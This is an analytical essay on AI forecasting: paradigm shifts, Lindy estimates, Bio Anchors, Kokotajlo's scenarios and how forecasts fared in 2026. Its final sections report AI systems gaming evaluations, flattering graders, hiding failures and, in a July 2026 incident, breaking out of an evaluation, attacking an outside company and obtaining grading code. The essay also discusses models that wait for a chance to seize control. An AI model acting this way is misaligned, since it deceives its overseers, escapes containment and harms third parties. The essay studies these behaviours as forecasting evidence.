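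He also wants AI to have a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action:

next state = f(present state, action)

A system with a good f can simulate actions and search for a sequence that achieves its goal, even in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search. Some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He proposes searching over abstract representations instead of words.

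Finally, he objects to the cost of correcting a language model with answers written by experts. People can ask endless questions, so a model that seems brilliant can fail on a basic one because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns an input such as a video into a simplified representation, and a second network learns to predict within that representation. Developers train the two together. The main difficulty is that the encoder can learn to give every input the same representation, which makes prediction trivially easy but useless.

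These reasons are most convincing for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world. They are less convincing for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers and no expert has to write them. LeCun partly acknowledges this. He also says he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text, so he has underestimated this approach before.

LeCun and Byrnes agree that a new paradigm is coming but expect it to arrive in very different ways. LeCun thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that good ideas can take decades to have an effect, as deep learning did. He dismisses the idea that a team of ten people working in secret could solve the problem within a few years. Byrnes expects most of the groundwork to appear in public papers that few people take seriously, so his scenario doesn't require secrecy, but it does require a small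 group to finish the job quickly. LeCun gives good reasons to doubt that a small group could do so.

### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

In a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against a conclusion that many people draw from views like LeCun's, that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be a long way off. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed and asks how new it would have to be. He argues that it will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The missing advance might then be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning itself.

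To estimate how long the next major advance will take, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years can be expected to last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in another nine. His list dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance of that size in another sixteen. He estimates a 25% chance of an advance the size of the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one the size of deep learning within five.

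He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Assume that we are living at a random moment in the gap between two great advances. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the next advance comes within x years whenever that fraction is at least t/(t + x). The chance of this is

1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

For t = 9, this gives a chance of 3/12 = 25% at three years and 9/18 = 50% at nine. The probability rises slowly after that, so there is still a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years. For t = 16, the chance reaches 25% at five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years.

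The formula's only input is the date of the last comparable advance, so the choice of that date determines the answer. The table uses dates from Alexander's list and counts back from 2026.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 4 |
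| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 9 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 16 |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 59 |

Someone who thinks the missing idea is no bigger than the step to reasoning models should expect it almost immediately. A person who thinks AI needs a new foundation, as different from deep learning as deep learning was from handwritten rules, might take the 1960s as the starting point and expect to wait most of a lifetime. Byrnes would probably reject every row, since he thinks the right algorithm belongs to a different line of research.

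The next advance as big as the transformer also might not be the one that AGI requires. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%. LeCun's "few" breakthroughs would take longer still.

Alexander answers a different worry, that the easy discoveries have already been made. Fields tend to attract more researchers as discoveries get harder, and he thinks this keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has been growing unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to contribute to the research, so he regards the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. That seems reasonable for the transformer row, although it is a judgement about AI research and doesn't follow from the formula.

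Despite these problems, the calculation supports Alexander's main point that even if AGI requires a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily decades away. Byrnes's own forecast, which ranges from 2030 to 2050, isn't very different. The transformer row gives a 31% chance of a comparable advance by 2030 and a 73% chance by 2050.

### Whether the trend would carry on

Alexander's other, bolder claim is that a new paradigm will begin where language models stop improving and continue "at the same rate", so a forecaster can extend today's trend without knowing which paradigm will be in use.

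Alexander's reason is commercial. While larger language models keep giving better results, the leading companies have no reason to take a risk on anything else. If scaling stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing ideas until one works. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander says scaling up took most of that time. The data centres now exist, so a new idea could have all the computing power it needs almost immediately.

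That last point could also support a jump. If a better algorithm can use a hundred times more computing power on the day it appears than the transformer could in 2017, there is no obvious reason to expect it to improve at the old rate. When developers adopted reasoning models, the most recent big change, the older kind of scaling had not stopped. Progress continued from where it was, as Alexander would expect, but nearly twice as fast.

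The trend in the best available system's performance can also hide a new approach that is improving faster. Suppose language models score 200 on some scale and gain 10 points a year, while an obscure new approach scores 50 and gains 150 points a year. For the first 13 months, the best score rises exactly as the trend predicts, so the record of best scores contains no sign of the new approach. After two years, the new approach scores 350 and language models score 220, so the forecast is too low by 130 points, or 13 years of progress at the old rate. Byrnes expects something like this, and points out that the curves relating computing power to performance already differ between the LSTM and the transformer.

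### Greenblatt's case for gradual progress

Ryan Greenblatt thinks progress would probably be gradual even under a new paradigm. He expects a slower transition mainly because of general observations, such as that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He says this expectation doesn't depend much on language models reaching superintelligence, and he has no strong view that they will.

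Greenblatt applies this to Byrnes's scenario in his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have an inefficient version, which they may combine with language models and will run on the largest computers available. He thinks someone will have used a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also doubts that a simple core means quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching today's models took many years of work.

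Greenblatt also uses Byrnes's example of AlphaZero against him. He estimates that the program needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5. (In a normal distribution, only about 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above the median.) AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power, but Greenblatt expects future AI to gain only about 1.2 when it is matching the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times more computing power, which nobody could add in a week.

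Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each of the brain's innovations must have been useful by itself. If there are twenty of them, researchers might find a few, build something moderately impressive, and then take years to find the rest.

Byrnes answered that he was only claiming a short distance between the first impressive result and superintelligence. A partial version wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do everything it could. He was also sceptical about combining the new AI with language models. He thinks the cortex is the important part, and that developers of language models already know about the brain's other useful tricks. Adding imitation might even do harm. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. She would probably learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat him.

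He roughly compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy supports his own view better, because those earlier programs played quite well and AlphaGo came from a large company with a great deal of computing power. If language models followed the same pattern, they would take over a large share of human work before anything replaced them, and the replacement would need a year or two and enormous resources.

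Byrnes's answer has become more plausible in one respect since 2025. As language models improve, a new approach has to do more to attract attention, so more of its development could go unnoticed. But Greenblatt's point about large computers seems stronger. If an inefficient version worked at all, somebody with a data centre would have good reason to run it at a scale where it did something new. Byrnes's answer depends on nearly all the useful parts being worthless until the last few are in place, which is unusual for a technology. Greenblatt still put the chance of a sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research at about 10%, counting only jumps worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

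### What would survive the change

Conclusions drawn from language models would not all fail together if a new paradigm arrived.

| Conclusion about | World-model AI (LeCun) | Brain-like AI (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Perhaps roughly right | Could be far too late |
| Capability levels | Still meaningful, but abilities may come in a different order | The same, and tests become less reliable |
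| Training incentives | Survive in a changed form | Survive, probably in a harsher form |
| Internal structure | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

Arrival dates are the easiest thing to reason about, because the best AI at any time is whichever kind is ahead. If language models keep improving, a new paradigm can only make powerful AI arrive earlier than the trend implies. Powerful AI arrives later only if language models stall and nothing replaces them promptly. Forecasters who worry about a new paradigm should therefore widen their estimates in both directions, instead of only pushing them later, as the people Alexander criticises do.

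Arguments about what a system of a given ability could do don't depend on how it works. Any AI that can do AI research will understand how people train AI, so that step in Cotra's argument about Alex still holds. But abilities may appear in a different order. Language models could discuss law and medicine long before they could carry out a long project, whereas Byrnes's system might start out knowing very little and be able to learn almost anything. Testing would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning could fail a test of a dangerous skill and work out how to do it days later.

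Cotra argues that training on an imperfect score rewards whatever exploits the imperfection, which should hold for any system that learns from rewards. Byrnes thinks this would matter more in a brain-like system. He attributes the fairly mild behaviour of today's models to their imitation of people, with only a little reinforcement learning added. A brain-like system would have the reinforcement learning and the planning without the imitation, so he regards the behaviour of current models as no evidence of how it would behave. In LeCun's design, the trouble would more likely come from the goal that people give the planner. If they specified the goal badly, a good search would find a plan that exploits the mistake.

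Findings about a model's internal structure would lose the most value. Safety researchers now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but LeCun wants the reasoning to happen in an abstract space without words. Tools for inspecting a network's weights might carry over in principle, since LeCun and Byrnes both expect some kind of neural network, but particular findings would not, such as which part of a transformer represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the weights change continually, as Byrnes expects, an inspection would soon be out of date.

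Some assumptions about the world around the AI could also prove wrong. Plans to regulate AI by tracking large data centres make sense if training needs one, but they would do little about Byrnes's ten chips.

### The proofs of 2026

Sceptics have often said that language models can only rearrange their training data, and Thane Ruthenis expected them to make no important discoveries. Mathematics is a good test of such claims, because a computer can check a proof and people can agree on whether a result is new.

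One of the year's results looks like a very useful rearrangement of known ideas. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. ChatGPT used a formula well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. The raw proof was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. Tao and a colleague then shortened it and saw further uses for the idea.

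In August an unreleased version of Claude went further, with a result on the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic reported that Claude had built on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), this took a day and a half and about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

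Then in November, Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who notes that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

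In 2025, Byrnes had used this problem to explain why nobody had yet found the brain's algorithm, pointing out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. The example still supports him in one way, since it shows that a discovery can take 167 years even when clever people are looking for it. But he also predicted that language models would contribute to the search for a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools do, like Google or a programming library, and that is now hard to believe. If language models do much of the work of finding the next paradigm, when it arrives depends on how fast they improve, which is a point in favour of Alexander's trend.

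The proofs refute the claim that language models can't produce important new results. It is less clear whether they also refute Byrnes's narrower claim about open-ended learning. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The conditions were also very different from Byrnes's sealed box, because Claude had learned the whole of published mathematics and a person helped choose the direction.

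It also matters whether the proof contains new concepts or only a very long chain of familiar steps. Byrnes had argued in the summer that the AI results of 2026 were small additions to human knowledge, because mathematicians with the right background could absorb them quickly. That argument does not apply to the new proof, which Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts at 60,000 pages and says people can barely read. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so a shorter version may make it easier to find out what the proof contains. If it rests on a new theory that Claude developed over those months, that would seriously weaken the case for Byrnes's wall.

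LeCun's position is harder to test this way. Generating many attempts and checking them is a form of search, and he says that systems that search are no longer pure language models. He can therefore accept every proof without changing his mind about the architecture. His predictions about robots and other work in the physical world could more easily be shown wrong, but theorems have little bearing on them.

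Byrnes mentioned an experiment that someone could run now. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A laboratory could build such a language, give a person and a model the same number of months to practice, and see which is still improving at the end.

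## How forecasts built on existing methods have turned out

Alexander expects today's trend to survive a paradigm change, and Byrnes expects it to break. Past forecasts offer some evidence about which is more likely. Researchers have extrapolated trends in other technologies for decades. Forecasters have done the same for modern AI for about six years, which is long enough to check some of their predictions.

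### Trends and jumps in other technologies

The simplest way to extend a trend is to assume that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, which is a general version of Moore's law about computer chips. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this assumption on historical data for 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock:

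y next year = y this year + μ + shock

They tested the model by "hindcasting", which means going back to a past date, estimating μ from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. If shocks in different years are unrelated and have a standard deviation of K, a forecast τ years ahead has an expected squared error of roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging μ. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 15 with 20 years of data and 30 with only five. Misjudging the trend becomes the bigger problem once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. AI's faster trend began in 2024, so on this rough standard nobody should extend it very confidently past 2028.

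Farmer and Lafond found that, after rescaling, forecast errors for many technologies and time spans followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a trend line is likely to be.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each year of the forecast. A 20-year forecast would then have about four times the logarithmic error of a ten-year one. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

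Trend forecasts can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of trend rules with expert judgement on six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

A trend line is most misleading when a technology suddenly leaps ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and an invention adds 200 at once, the jump equals about a century of progress. Twenty of the trends had jumps of at least ten years, and 12 of those had at least one jump of a century or more that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

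The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. Some famous inventions produced no large jump. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, was not ten years ahead of the previous trend in image recognition (though the researchers had only two years of earlier data). Telecommunications passed through several technologies between 1840 and 2015 without a ten-year jump in the main measure of performance. These cases support Alexander's view, although the case of nuclear weapons supports Byrnes's.

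Sometimes the pace of progress changed instead. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI progress also accelerated in 2024, but by much less.

### Bio Anchors and its missing decades

The best-known forecast of this kind for AI is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train powerful AI, and how fast the effective compute available to developers was growing. In simplified form:

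years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation used now) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she used several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of the human brain, and another from all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. Her weighted average of these guesses gave a central date in the 2050s.

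In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of its premises had held up. AI had improved largely through more computation, and Cotra had roughly predicted both the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices. She had assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. Her inputs, which also included some smaller errors in the same direction, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

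Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to powerful AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to cover that distance at different growth rates, assuming steady growth from 2020.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's (methods improve 1.3-fold a year) | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with methods at 1.7-fold, the rate in her main source | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
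| The same, with methods at 3-fold, as measured later | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Methods and hardware both as measured later | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Measured hardware growth, with the sixfold estimate for methods | 21.6 | 9 | 2029 |

Cotra's published date was later than the one in the first row because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. Correcting for methods alone removes nine of the 22 years.

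Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for powerful AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system nobody has built yet. Alexander attributes her error to methods improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, since matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger nostalgebraist complained about that at the time.

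An error in a forecast's growth rate compounds over time. If a forecast assumes 1.3-fold yearly progress and the actual rate is threefold, it will be too low by a factor of about 20,000 after twelve years. People sometimes defend rough estimates because their errors tend to cancel, but this applies to errors in random directions that don't compound. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five.

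Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method when the report came out. He didn't trust the biological anchors, and he expected a paradigm shift that no estimate of algorithmic progress could capture. He also argued that if deep learning would produce powerful AI only in the 2050s, people would probably find a better method first, so it should arrive sooner.

Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but that the paradigm shift has not happened. He considers reasoning models too small a change to count. Some critics of his review reply that these models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because they let developers benefit from extra computation while a model is in use, which Cotra's calculation left out. They also think averaging several guesses is worthless if the process that produced them is not grounded in reality, and cite the evolution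 anchor as an example. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the forecast date.

Bio Anchors did badly as a forecast. It gave less than a 10% chance to powerful AI arriving as early as the current median estimate. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that it was overconfident because it treated important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges. Still, nobody could have worked out a date from Yudkowsky's objection alone, whereas Cotra's calculation gives roughly the currently expected date once a single input is corrected. That correction needed hindsight, and powerful AI has not arrived, so the currently expected date could be wrong too.

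### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he wrote it by reasoning through "the implications of the technology that was already available" and looking for the obvious next step.

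Starting from models that predict text, he forecast chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, then groups of models that check each other's work, which he called bureaucracies. All of these now exist under other names. He also expected AI companies to earn back their training costs by about 2023, and guessed that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

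*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the 35 predictions that *What 2026 Looks Like* made for 2022–2024. It rates 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. As one would expect, accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead, from seven of nine right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the counts are rough.

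Kokotajlo's largest mistakes were about society. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate systems for people with different politics. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers did combine language models with reinforcement learning, as he had imagined, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead of games. This partial success fits quite well with the view that powerful AI needs no new principles.

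Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In February 2026, two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the story's progress takes about 18 months. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

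Individual predictions varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on its published graph, which contained an error. Whether that prediction counts as accurate therefore depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

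Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that in both scenarios the technical forecasts mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not. For example, *AI 2027* forecast that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Kokotajlo either predicted revenue and the number of users well or guessed too low, even though both are facts about society. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but he told Collier that the number was already in the billions. He could extend existing trends to forecast revenue and users, but he had no trend line for what governments or political movements would decide to do with the technology.

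### A year of changing dates

AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times, in both directions. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its earlier model had, and predicted that AI would speed up AI research less before then. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

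In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised their forecast only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and mainly changed how they made it. They had been extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, or whether any length does. So they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

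The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

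Their main evidence was METR's study of progress at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI itself now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. One can get close to their figure by taking 80% of the extra speed:

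1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This speed-up would put AI research five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which had looked too fast all year. Under the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, it got accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9. Putting the lower figure into the same formula gives a speed-up of only 1.08, which would hardly justify a revision. METR calls the 80% a guess, and its public report leaves out the specific evidence that growth in training compute cannot explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

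The group's dates moved later by several years and then earlier again within twelve months. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but shifts this large are a reason to treat any one date as uncertain by at least a few years.

### Progress faster than expected

Many other forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events). Its table includes some of Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most.

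| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
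| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, settling another Millennium Prize problem.

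Todd traces several of the errors to the change of pace in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending the new trend would have worked better. Todd also misread how test scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

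AI systems can go from failing almost all of a new test to solving most of it within a year. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. He gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. The near-zero first scores were therefore poor evidence that the test would stay hard for AI systems.

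The Epoch Capabilities Index rose more smoothly. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate, and AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress. Changes in the rate of progress have caused more errors in AI forecasts than sudden jumps have.

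Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that survey participants came close on FrontierMath and were about 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where Lifland and Kokotajlo report that participants predicted 88% and the result was 81%.

AI's performance on practical tasks has also lagged behind its test scores. In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August she reviewed those predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). Her forecast for the length of programming tasks AI could complete had already looked too conservative in March. But she had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and could not find a clear case of it. She had also given it a 20% chance of organising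 a wedding for 100 guests, which no AI system had done. She thinks poor reliability and judgement hold agents back on projects like these.

### Did Cotra's model predict how AI would behave?

Cotra's 2022 analysis of a hypothetical AI called Alex mainly predicted behaviour, which is harder to grade than dates or test scores. She reasoned that Alex would come to understand its training, do whatever scored well, and eventually try to take control. By the end of 2026, researchers had documented some of this in real systems.

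| Behaviour in Cotra's model | What people observed in 2025–2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it is an AI system in training or under test | Common in leading models | Appeared |
| Exploits mistakes in how people or tests score it | Common, including flattery and hidden failures | Appeared |
| Interferes with the scoring process | A few cases, mostly around evaluations | Appeared in a limited form |
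| Behaves well whenever misbehaviour would be noticed | Several incidents were conspicuous and costly | Mostly failed to appear |
| Waits for a real chance and then seizes control | No known case | Failed to appear so far |

The first two forecasts are the clearest successes. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was being tested, and even Turner accepts that AI systems often exploit faulty scoring.

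The most striking case of interference came in July 2026, when many OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked an outside company. METR investigated and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluators scored them. OpenAI said that a few agents also changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. The agents' behavior was closer to Cotra's account than most people would have expected in 2022, but it fell far short of permanently seizing the scoring process and defending it against humans.

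The incident also counts against one part of her model. Alex plays the training game well, so it misbehaves only where it expects to gain. The agents of July attracted the attention of investigators, and their developer later changed how it trains and contains its models. Mythos 5 reasoned badly in the AISI exercise that month. Neither looks like the work of a careful strategist. A kludge of narrow habits, in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, seems to explain such behaviour at least as well. (There may be a selection effect, since people are more likely to discover clumsy misbehaviour than the careful kind.)

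Nobody has reported an AI system that waited for a chance to take over and then tried. This counts little against Cotra's model, because she expected such an attempt only once AI was doing most research. It doesn't support her model either, since optimists also predict good behaviour before then. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly complained that people can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

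Collier notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which AI could apparently profit from treachery, get confusing results, and argue about what they meant. This was close to what happened. *AI 2027* was less accurate in claiming that incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 would no longer happen in ordinary use. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts.

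### Luck, memory and rival methods

A few famous successes are weak evidence for a method, because people forget most forecasts that fail. Suppose 200 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. About two of them will get at least nine right, and those two may become well known. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay could owe part of its fame to this kind of luck. *AI 2027* is a better test, because people were already watching when he and his colleagues published it. Progress in 2025 was moderately slower than it predicted, which is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers regarded as science fiction.

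There are few independent cases. Kokotajlo used Cotra's work on scaling when he wrote the first scenario, and he led the second and helped grade it. Outside this group, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated trends in computation to predict AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a reader judged three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

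Forecasts look less accurate in complete collections than in the famous examples. State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. *2025 in AI predictions* gathers forecasts from many people, including several that were too optimistic. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This happened in 2026, so the forecast was off by less than a year, while the median researcher's was off by nearly three decades.

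Expert surveys have sometimes been accurate. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with events about six years later and concludes that, overall, they were "just right". Respondents to the 2024 survey did much worse on mathematics, but that is only one question, and Todd chose it because the error was so large.

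Todd's comparison is more useful because different groups answered the same questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done fairly well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, since company leaders also see unreleased systems and can influence the results. Todd's own mistake is better evidence, because adjusting the recent trend back towards the older one, as a cautious forecaster often should, made the predictions worse.

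Abstract theory is hard to score in the same way because it rarely includes measurable forecasts. Omohundro's argument about idealised agents, for example, gives no date, test score or revenue figure. It does predict power-seeking, as Cotra's model does. But Cotra also predicted that systems would flatter their evaluators and exploit badly designed tests. Those predictions follow from how developers train AI, not from the general idea of a rational agent, and they are the ones people have been able to confirm most often.
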